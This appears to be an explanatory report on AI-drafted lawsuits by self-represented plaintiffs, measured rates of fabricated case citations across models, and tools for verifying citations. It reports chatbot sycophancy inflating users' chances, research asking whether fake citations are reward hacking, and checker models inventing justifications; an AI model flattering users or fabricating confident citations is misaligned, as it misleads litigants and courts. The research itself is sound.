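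The dismissals came early, which fits this explanation because defendants normally file a motion to dismiss before they answer the complaint. But courts can also dismiss a case early for lack of jurisdiction or because the plaintiff stopped responding. Cohen-Sasson suggests analyzing the dismissal opinions. If judges criticized complaints for missing facts no more often in flagged cases than in unflagged ones, the explanation would be much less plausible.

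Individual cases have had mixed results. James Tyminski, an Ohio defense lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case, although Tyminski believed a lawyer could have recovered something for her. If he is right, bad drafting ruined a viable case. Zhong, the Google manager who sued four universities, said AI had helped him partly defeat a motion to dismiss.

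### Weaker cases and agreeable chatbots

The second explanation is that faster drafting brings weaker cases to court. Suppose that winning would be worth $20,000 to a plaintiff, who needs 30 hours to write a complaint and values that time at $20 an hour. With the $405 filing fee, suing costs $1,005, which is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 5%. If a chatbot cuts the drafting to three hours, the cost falls to $465 and the break-even chance to 2.3%. Plaintiffs with stronger cases still file, but those with chances between 2.3% and 5% now file too, which lowers the average chance of winning. Cohen-Sasson calls the obstacle that chatbots remove a "friction filter", according to Law360 Pulse.

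Shah and Levy expected the same effect but found little sign of it. By mid-2025, the number of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days had roughly doubled, and courts dismissed 63% of them. If courts still dismissed 60% of the kinds of cases people would have filed anyway, they dismissed about 66% of the added ones, which therefore look only slightly weaker. One possible reason is that drafting had been hard enough to keep out people with good claims too. Another is that some of the new plaintiffs have stronger cases that they would previously have hired a lawyer to file.

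The third explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which raises the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning. Someone with a 1% chance shouldn't sue at either price in the example, but might if a chatbot made the chance seem like 10%. A lawyer would probably advise against it. Sycophancy could therefore bring in even weaker cases than the lower cost of suing would alone.

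Sycophancy is well documented in general, but Cohen-Sasson had no record of what plaintiffs asked chatbots or what answers they got. He recommends experiments with lay users. A simple one would give people the same weak dispute and randomly assign them a chatbot that either validates their view or points out the problems. If both groups were equally willing to sue, sycophancy would be a poor explanation for weak filings.

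Only the cheap-drafting explanation has been tested at all directly, and the result gives it modest support at best. The other two explanations remain plausible guesses. It's also too early to assume there is a 7.5-point difference to explain, since right-censoring could account for much of it.

### The value of getting to court

Even with a higher dismissal rate, plaintiffs may benefit from AI if it lets them bring grievances to court that they otherwise couldn't. Cohen-Sasson argues that taking part in the legal system has democratic and personal value even for those who lose.

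If more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more people succeed. Shah and Levy found that settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900, though they don't report what the settlements were worth.

The argument that AI helps people be heard in court is weaker for cases that end almost immediately. Nearly half of the finished flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, so those plaintiffs never got a formal response to their allegations. Some also paid $405 to file. Joshua Levy told Law360 Pulse that it is still unclear whether people are getting substantively greater access to justice.

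### Do citations signal quality in lawyers' work?

Some evidence suggests that lawyers' briefs with more citations did better before chatbots. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) applied machine learning to the briefs in 444 federal employment cases from 2007 to 2018 to predict rulings on summary judgment. Summary judgment is a request to decide a case without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. The number of citations was among the best predictors in several of their models.

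The cases lawyers cited predicted the outcome better than the number of citations did. In one analysis, Tippett and colleagues scored each feature on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The number of citations scored 0.035, while a measure of how often other briefs citing the same cases had won scored 0.207. The side that filed the brief was a much better predictor, at 0.481, because employers made nearly all the requests and won 76% of them.

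The most informative citations were mostly to appeals court decisions on narrow sets of facts. One was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, which held that a personality conflict can be a legitimate reason for firing someone. Citing it could help an employer whose case had similar facts. The researchers learned little from citations to famous Supreme Court decisions on the general standard, because so many briefs on both sides cited them. Strings of five or more citations tended to hurt a brief's chances, and all eleven briefs that shared no citations with any other brief lost.

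Tippett and colleagues caution that they couldn't separate the quality of the lawyering from the strength of the case, since a lawyer with a strong case may find more precedents to cite. They also treated the citation count as a rough measure of effort and resources, because finding relevant cases took time and often an expensive database. A chatbot can add a citation in seconds, so the count is now a much poorer measure of effort.

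There are other reasons the findings don't transfer easily to complaints by people without lawyers. The study covered briefs, where legal argument belongs, and counted only citations to cases. It measured citations per brief, not per 1,000 words, and longer briefs did slightly better. Tippett and colleagues also cite earlier research in which documents written by self-represented litigants poorly predicted how judges would decide.

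A newer study, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), covers far more cases but gives little information about citations. It used 835,190 documents from 102,721 state and federal cases, all filed between 1996 and 2022. At each new filing, a model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement.

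The model used 98 features of each document and case, including the number of citations, the document's length, how specific its facts were and how much of it was boilerplate. The five most important features all measured how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. Lera and colleagues don't report a separate effect for citations. Their seven areas of law don't include civil rights, although some civil rights claims may fall under employment. They counted dismissals as losses for the plaintiff, including some that followed a private settlement.

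### Does density itself predict dismissal?

No published study appears to test whether citation density itself predicts dismissal. Cohen-Sasson's results are for flagged complaints as a group, so they don't show whether courts dismiss the densest ones more often.

Suppose that courts dismissed 51% of unflagged complaints in the half with denser citations and 56% in the other half, and that the figures for flagged complaints were 58% and 64%. These invented rates average 53.5% for unflagged complaints and 61% for flagged ones, almost exactly what Cohen-Sasson found. In this example, courts dismissed complaints with denser citations less often within each group. Swapping the rates between the halves would reverse that pattern without changing the averages.

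Cohen-Sasson already has the citation density and outcome of each finished case, so he could check which pattern is real. He would need to compare complaints with the same flag status, type of suit, district and filing quarter, and follow every case for the same length of time. He should also account for how many specific facts each complaint alleges. Otherwise, citations could appear to hurt complaints that are dense only because they allege few facts, when the real problem is the missing facts.

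## How often models produce false citations

Citation density includes both real and invented citations, so those in a dense complaint may be all real, all invented or a mixture. The number invented depends on the model's fabrication rate, the share of its case citations that are fabricated. In a 92-prompt experiment on ChatGPT models, Liu and colleagues measured rates of about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures exclude real cases that a model misquotes or misdescribes.

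### Five kinds of false citation

Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations that courts have discussed into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | There is no such case |
| Mismatched name | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, 2019 WL 1396975 | The Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong pincite | 830 F.3d at 511 | The passage is on page 514 |
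| Misquotation | *Chambers v. NASCO*, for courts' power "to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" | The quotation isn't in the opinion |
| Misstated holding | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule that plaintiffs must show the precise defamatory content and its origin | The opinion doesn't address the point |

Four of the examples come from real filings. The researchers made up the pincite error for their test set because the filing they discuss under that heading had no pincites.

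Non-existent cases and mismatched names are fabricated citations, and a database lookup can expose both. Wrong pincites, misquotations and misstated holdings are misrepresented authority. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, points out that finding these errors requires the text of the opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the commercial legal database Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court decisions using much the same categories, except the one for pincites.

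Liu and colleagues list 17 similar small errors that lawyers made in appellate briefs before ChatGPT existed, such as "216 F.3d 659" for 276 F.3d 659. If a model had made that slip in the 92-prompt experiment, the citation would have counted as a fabrication because its number doesn't match the case name.

### How a model writes a case that doesn't exist

A language model working without a database has no list of cases to consult. It writes a citation the way it writes everything else, one fragment at a time, using probabilities learned from its training text. Suppose a draft has just stated that courts must read a self-represented plaintiff's complaint liberally. The next steps might be:

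1. The model begins a citation, because in legal writing one usually follows a sentence like that.
2. It writes two party names that suit the subject, perhaps a surname, "v." and a prison official.
3. It adds a volume number, a reporter and a first page. There are only a few common reporters, so this part nearly always has the right form.
4. It adds a court and a year that fit the reporter and volume.

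If the model has learned the case well, nearly all the probability at each step falls on the correct name or number. Otherwise the probability is spread over many candidates that look equally good, and the model still produces one of them. For example, if it has a 90% chance of getting the volume right and a 90% chance of getting the page right, both will be correct 81% of the time. With chances of 20% and 10%, both will be correct only 2% of the time, but the citation will look just as convincing.

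An invented number can also belong to a real case. One model in the experiment cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that reference leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Errors can spread through a conversation because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues from. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models in conversations of three questions and answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared in later answers.

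### Why rare cases are harder than famous ones

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes facts that follow a pattern from arbitrary ones. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. A case's volume and page numbers are mostly arbitrary too. The year narrows down the volume, but no one could work out from the dispute in *Harris v. Mills* that the opinion starts on page 66.

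For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors based on the singleton rate, which is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − corrections

If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's estimate that when many items in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The 20% figure needs only small corrections when there is a lot of training data, each question has many possible wrong answers, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The result applies to models after the first stage of training, before developers tune them to answer users.

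The citation for *Miranda v. Arizona* appears in a huge number of opinions and briefs, so a model has many chances to learn it. The citation for a routine district court decision may appear once or never.

Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to make up answers about little-known artworks and research papers than about nonexistent ones, where they more often declined to answer. The researchers suggest that a few traces in the training data make models more likely to guess. They didn't test court decisions, but many minor cases would leave similar traces.

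But rarity can't explain all the differences between models. In the 92-prompt experiment, the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, and one of them had the lowest fabrication rate.

### Why training can reward guessing

A model could avoid fabricating a case by writing that it doesn't know a suitable one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage this. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who choose models by their scores on such tests will favor those that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

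One proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then lose eight points on average, so the model would do better to decline. Guessing would raise the expected score only if the answer had more than a 90% chance of being right.

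Models asked for case law usually give a specific answer, even when it is wrong. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, gave 21 models legal questions based on 1,000 real US opinions and asked for the authorities those opinions had cited. The models had no database to search, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. On tasks that involved finding cases or citations, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific case or citation in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced the confident wrong answers but didn't produce more correct ones.

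These scores aren't fabrication rates, because a model lost points for naming a real, relevant case that the court hadn't cited. The instruction to list citations directly also encouraged the model to answer.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the role of training more directly, using 900 questions about federal case law, science and medicine. The study compared 12 versions of openly available models, some from before the later stages of training and some from after. This table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one citation that was fabricated or didn't support the claim:

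| Model version | Neutral question | Question asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After later training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request for citations mattered more than the length of the answer. In the trained models, the share was 28 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Trained and untrained models also differed in the same way on the legal questions alone. The untrained models seldom cited anything, so their low figures don't show that they were careful.

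Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Training might reward answers that look well sourced, or it might make models better at following instructions, including requests for citations they can't supply. Naboulsi also predicted that training would raise fabrication most for obscure but real sources, and it didn't. The percentages are high partly because a third of the questions had no correct citation, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

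Still, a plaintiff who asks a model only for a statement of facts and claims might get fewer fabricated citations than one who demands supporting case law.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, was the first systematic study of legal errors by public chatbots. It found that general-purpose models were wrong at least 58% of the time, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. That result is now mainly of historical interest, and it comes from models answering questions about cases, such as what a given decision held, rather than drafting documents.

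Even that study probably missed some errors. It judged answers about holdings by whether a model answered consistently, so a model that repeated the same mistake would pass. When Liu and colleagues checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw, they found only 42 correct, but the original study had passed 115.

Liu and colleagues' own experiment provides the best series for case citations in drafted documents:

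| Model | Fabrication rate | About one citation in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.23% | 81 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% | 15 |

GPT-5.1's false citation rate is more than five times that of the best GPT-4o version, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The rate is still about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, and the study doesn't establish why it rose again.

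They call their figures a conservative lower bound because they count a real case as correct even when it is cited for something it never held. The figures are a lower bound for false citations as a whole, but the fabrication rate for ordinary complaints could be lower. They modeled their prompts on filings with fabricated citations, which may make fabrication unusually likely. They also describe no search tool in this experiment, and a chatbot that looks up cases could do better.

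### What a legal database fixes

Legal research tools reduce fabrication through retrieval. They search a database, put the passages they find into the prompt, and have the model answer from them. The model can then copy a case name and number instead of reconstructing them. Lexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" on this basis.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested what are now older versions of AI legal research tools and found errors on 17% to 33% of queries. The errors included answers that misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support them, so many involved real cases.

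Error rates per answer also can't be compared directly with error rates per citation. If each answer had five citations and each citation were equally and independently likely to be false, error rates of 17% and 33% per answer would correspond to only 3.7% and 7.7% per citation. The gap between 33% and GPT-5.1's 6.57% therefore doesn't show that legal tools are worse than ChatGPT.

Retrieval helps most in getting models to cite sources that exist. On questions about scientific research, Fan and colleagues found that web search cut the share of claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

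On legal questions, most of which came from *Hallucination-Free?*, search helped less. It lowered Opus's overall error rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. These rates include both wrong references and unsupported claims. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and another language model graded the answers.

A search can also return the wrong case, or a model can misread the right one. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of New York opinions and asked whether they supported particular claims. Even the strongest models accepted some claims that the opinions didn't support. They had more trouble recognizing when an opinion didn't address a claim than when it contradicted one.

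A cited case may also be real and accurately described but no longer good law. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. This error doesn't fit any of Liu and colleagues' five kinds, and checking that the case exists won't reveal it.

### Results from 2026

In the newest results, some models rarely invent legal citations, at least to statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether each cited section existed. The best models almost never invented one, even from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented sections at rates at or near zero.

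Some smaller models still did badly because they rarely or never used the tool. Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited, and OpenThai 2.0 Legal 19.4%. In one comparison without search, specialized legal training lowered the rate only a little, from 14.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 11.1% for its legal version.

These results may not carry over to American case law. Legal writers repeatedly cite a country's limited set of main statutes, while US courts have published millions of opinions, many rarely cited. No published study appears to give a fabrication rate for US complaints drafted by a model released in 2026, so there is no good basis for assuming that the latest models still fabricate 6.57% of their case citations, or that they have stopped.

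Measured rates also depend heavily on the database used for checking. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same text from four AI systems against two versions of one national legal registry. The apparent error rate was 15% to 21% with one version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the systems also changed.

The same thing could happen with US cases. About 10% of the citations in the pre-ChatGPT appellate briefs studied by Liu and colleagues were missing from CourtListener. Counting every missing citation as fabricated would give a fabrication rate of about 10% for lawyers who had no chatbot. The researchers avoided this in the 92-prompt experiment by also checking Westlaw.

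### The chance of at least one fabrication

A plaintiff or judge may care less about the rate per citation than about whether a complaint contains any fabrication at all. If each case citation has the same chance *p* of being fabricated, independently of the others, then for *n* citations:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that all *n* citations are genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Cohen-Sasson's median densities for non-form complaints, a 5,000-word complaint would have about 20 citations if it predated ChatGPT (3.98 per 1,000 words) and 30 if it was AI-flagged (6.01). The table gives the chance of at least one fabrication, assuming that a model supplied every citation and that all of them were to cases. It also includes a complaint with only ten case citations.

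| Case citations | *p* = 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | *p* = 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 49% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% |
| 30 | 31% | 87% |

The fabrication rate affects the chance of at least one false citation more than citation density does here. Going from 20 citations to 30 raises that chance by 9 points at the rate for the best GPT-4o version and by 13 points at the rate for GPT-5.1. Switching from that GPT-4o version to GPT-5.1 raises it by 52 points, to 74%, for a complaint with 20 citations. At the GPT-4o rate, a complaint would need about 110 case citations, or 22 per 1,000 words, to reach 74%.

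Most complaints should have fewer case citations than the table's larger totals, because Cohen-Sasson's count includes statutes and regulations. A model is very unlikely to get 42 U.S.C. § 1983 wrong because it appears so often in legal writing. If 20 of a complaint's 30 citations were to familiar statutes, the ten-citation row would give a better estimate. Repeated citations also lower *n*, since a model that cites the same case three times has had only one chance to invent it.

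Fabrications probably cluster as well, which breaks the assumption of independence. A model may invent several citations in a complaint about an obscure area of law and none in one that relies on famous cases. If every complaint had 30 case citations and GPT-5.1's overall fabrication rate stayed at 6.57%, but all the fabrications fell in a quarter of the complaints, then 25% of complaints would contain a fabrication instead of 87%. The affected complaints would average nearly eight each.

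## How false citations are found

Checking whether a cited case exists can take seconds, but checking what it says takes longer, because someone has to read the opinion.

### Checking a citation step by step

| Step | What it can catch | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract each citation | Incomplete citations, such as one with no volume number | The document |
| 2. Look up the volume, reporter and first page | Cases that don't exist | A case-law database |
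| 3. Compare the name, court and year | A real reference attached to the wrong case name | The same database |
| 4. Open the cited page | Wrong pincites | The opinion, with its printed page numbers |
| 5. Compare the quotation | Misquotations | The text of the opinion |
| 6. Read whether the case supports the point | Misstated holdings | The text, and some legal judgment |
| 7. Check that the case is still good law | Decisions that a court has since overturned | A citator, which tracks how later decisions treat a case |

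A complaint might cite *Harris v. Mills*, 572 F.3d 66, 72 (2d Cir. 2009), for the duty to read a self-represented person's papers liberally. The checker confirms that "572 F.3d 66" leads to *Harris*, then turns to page 72, compares any quoted words with the original, and reads enough to see whether the court stated that rule. A citator then shows whether a later decision has undermined it.

A citation can pass one check and fail the next. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware fee dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A reviewer could still find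 these errors by reading the cases, but no longer by checking quotations.

### CourtListener's lookup tool

CourtListener has a free Citation Lookup page for steps 2 and 3. Hicks explains that if someone pastes in a longer passage, the page looks up only the first citation. People can also connect CourtListener to some AI assistants, which can then look up real cases while drafting.

A programmer can check a whole document at once through the tool's API, which lets other software send it text. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* puts the database at 18,119,492 citations, up from the nearly ten million that Free Law Project (2024) reported at launch. Since May, Free Law Project (2026) has included API access in its memberships, with higher limits for higher tiers.

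The API extracts citations with eyecite and returns a result for each one:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The database has a case at that reference | 576 U.S. 644 (*Obergefell v. Hodges*) |
| Not found | The form is valid, but the database has no such case | 1 U.S. 200 |
| Unknown reporter | It looks like a citation, but the database doesn't recognize the reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
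| Several matches | The reference fits more than one case | 1 H. 150, which fits both an Ohio and a Hawaii case |

One request can contain up to 64,000 characters, or about 50 pages, and the API looks up at most 250 citations per request and 60 per minute. Those limits are generous for a complaint. More seriously, the tool doesn't look up statutes, law journals, "Id." or "supra", so it would miss an invented section of the United States Code.

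None of the tool's results shows that a case name is wrong. If a complaint cited "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", the tool would report it as found because 15 F.3d 1338 is a real reference, though to *Cinel v. Connick*. The user would have to notice the different name.

The tool doesn't check pincites either, and a pincite in a short-form citation can cause a false alarm. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 looked up "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". The tool searched for a case at page 608 and found none, because the cited case, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, begins on page 599.

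### Real cases that look fabricated

A "not found" result can mean that a case doesn't exist or only that CourtListener doesn't list it under that citation. In the pre-ChatGPT appellate briefs that Liu and colleagues studied, 2,854 of the 27,949 citations (10.2%) were missing from CourtListener. Most of the missing citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases. CourtListener may have the same decisions without those numbers.

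Liu and colleagues don't calculate how often a simple checker would be wrong as a result, but their figures allow an estimate. Suppose that a program catches every fabrication but also treats every missing citation as fabricated. If *p* is the fabrication rate and *m* is the share of genuine citations missing from the database, then:

share of alarms that are right = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*)

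The table applies this to 10,000 case citations, using the fabrication rates of two ChatGPT models.

| | GPT-5.1 (6.57%) | Best GPT-4o (1.23%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations, all caught | 657 | 123 |
| Genuine citations | 9,343 | 9,877 |
| Genuine citations missing from CourtListener | 954 | 1,009 |
| Total alarms | 1,611 | 1,132 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 41% | 11% |

When fabricated citations are rare, even a modest share of genuine cases missing from the database will trigger more alarms than the fabrications do. As models improve and fabricate less often, a flagged citation becomes less likely to be fabricated.

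The estimate assumes that a chatbot's genuine citations are missing as often as those in lawyers' briefs. They might be missing less often if chatbots rarely cite decisions by Westlaw number, or more often if newer models keep citing obscure cases.

Automated citation checks can mistake real references for fabricated ones. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no real work. The corrected figure is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. None of the 939 citations that the first audit flagged as phantoms corresponded to a fabricated reference. The software had often garbled identifiers when reading them from PDFs, and it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

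İlter's method records a failed lookup separately from a completed search that found nothing. Court staff could make the same distinction, since a scanning error or an interrupted connection isn't evidence against a plaintiff. Naboulsi found that when a language model checked citations through live web searches and the searches worked poorly, it failed to confirm real works and tended to call them fabricated.

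A second search can resolve many of these alarms. When CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited it. Searching by case name or docket number can also find a decision that CourtListener holds without its Westlaw number, but this doesn't confirm that the Westlaw number in the citation is correct.

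### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI can check citations. It has 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. The researchers took 1,000 of the excerpts from appellate briefs written before ChatGPT and put errors into half of them. The other 300 are the model-written answers from *Large Legal Fictions* that the team had checked against Westlaw.

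Five models had access to CourtListener and web search and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation, opening an opinion or searching its text. The test also included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools. Recall is the share of errors that a checker caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
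|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but nearly three in five of its flags were wrong. About three in four of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 would suit a plaintiff checking a draft before filing, because dismissing a wrong flag takes only a few minutes. A judge deciding whether to question someone about a citation would want Claude Code, since its flags are more often right, and should still confirm the error by hand.

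Precision would probably be lower on real documents because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations are false. If only 6.57% were false, GPT-5's precision would fall to about 13% and Claude Code's to about 41%. These rough estimates assume that neither system flags the same citation twice and that both would catch errors and wrongly flag correct citations at the same rates as in the benchmark.

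### Which errors the checkers miss

Recall varied much more for errors within a real case than for cases that don't exist. These are the results with search:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
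| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Claude Code caught 93.5% of the non-existent cases, 83.8% of the mismatched names, 71.7% of the misquotations and 66.4% of the misstated holdings.

The perfect scores for non-existent cases may overstate how well such cases can be detected. Liu and colleagues created those citations with reporters that don't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". Chatbots usually invent a case in a real reporter, which is harder to tell from a genuine case that the database lacks. The misquotations were a harder test, because the researchers replaced only one or two words with synonyms.

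Wrong pincites were hard to catch partly because some page numbers weren't available. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers' editions, so a free copy can contain the full text of an opinion without showing where each page begins. Even a better model would need another source for the page numbers.

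The checkers also differed in how they handled real cases that CourtListener doesn't list. The test excerpts contained 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 from other sources and left 33 undecided, which is sensible when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

The base-rate problem would be much smaller if a checker had Claude Code's rate of false alarms on unlisted cases. If it still caught every fabrication, about 86% of its alarms would be correct at a 6.57% fabrication rate, and 53% at 1.23%.

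### Long documents

LePhantomCite tests whether AI can check excerpts from briefs, not entire briefs. Half the excerpts have two citations or fewer, and none has more than 17. Liu and colleagues also left out the 44 briefs with more than 200 citations.

Even with short excerpts, GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit 29.5% of the time. Of the errors it missed, 36.7% were due to running out of steps and 30.6% to unreliable behavior, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of excerpts.

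GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or about 4.4 per citation. At that rate, a complaint with 18 case citations would take about 80 steps, and an average appellate brief with 87 would take nearly 400. Raising the step limit would help but cost more, and the model would still have to keep track of what it had already confirmed. When the researchers tried organizing the search another way, it lost track as the number of steps grew.

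Splitting a document into short passages would make each check easier, but the program would still need to link each short-form citation to the full citation, which might be ten pages earlier.

### Whether a real case supports the point

Deciding whether a case supports a point is harder to automate than looking up the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on citations from court opinions and briefs. Each model received a passage, one of its citations and the cited text, and had to decide whether the text supported the point. If the citation gave a specific page or page range (a pincite), the model received only those pages.

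Verma created errors by replacing a citation with one to an unrelated case or by changing only the page number. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in citations from court opinions and 52% to 83% in those from briefs.

In one example, a passage quoted a rule that courts must analyze statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a sentence that isn't on page 371. It gave invented justifications like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, so a checker's explanation isn't a substitute for reading the page.

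Among the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted for a quotation, 92% didn't contain the quoted words, so an ordinary text search would have exposed them. The search would also flag some harmless differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking", but a person can dismiss those at a glance.

Verma told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of wrong pages, up from 55.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%. Every model showed the same tradeoff. With the instructions, the models flagged more citations but didn't get much better at telling good ones from bad ones.

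These figures measure whether the cited page supports the point, which is a strict test. If a citation gives page 371 but the case supports the point on page 364, most judges would treat that as a small error. Three legal analysts also disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels in a sample, so the models may have been right to accept a few of the altered citations.

Models did much better when they had the whole opinion. Demir and Canbaz tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about New York decisions, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% correctly. It may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to help build the test. Across all seven, the models accepted as supported 15.4% of the claims that an opinion didn't address, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. This is worrying for AI-drafted complaints, which may cite a real case that never discusses the point.

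Some of the errors would hardly matter in court. For example, several models accepted a description of an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The description was accurate, but the opinion gave only the number of the statute on that offense. Only eight claims were wrongly accepted by all seven models, so a court could run several models and have a person read the cases on which they disagree.

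### Whether the case is still good law

The last step is to check that no court has since overturned the decision. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with commercial citators: Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors read later decisions and mark the earlier case with a warning if a court has overruled, criticized or limited it. A 2018 study by Hellyer found that the citators missed or mislabeled a substantial share of these negative treatments.

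*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) used Hellyer's corrected labels to test whether language models could classify how a later court treated an earlier case. The models were given the passage in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time when choosing among five broad categories. It recognized only 21 of the 30 treatments that invalidated the earlier case, which are the most important ones for a lawyer to catch.

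A working citator would also have to find the later decision. Demir and Canbaz could retrieve only 239 of the 329 later decisions they wanted from CourtListener. If the decision that overruled a case is missing, even a perfect classifier can't detect the overruling. Free Law Project is still building a free citator and is testing it with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

### Who can afford to check

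Self-represented people are in the worst position to check citations. In decisions that Liu and colleagues cite, courts have noted that many don't know a chatbot can invent a case. Those who do know can use CourtListener for the first steps, but Westlaw and Lexis require a subscription or charge up to $100 per query. A plaintiff who can't find a case on CourtListener may therefore be unable to tell whether it was invented or is available only on a paid service.

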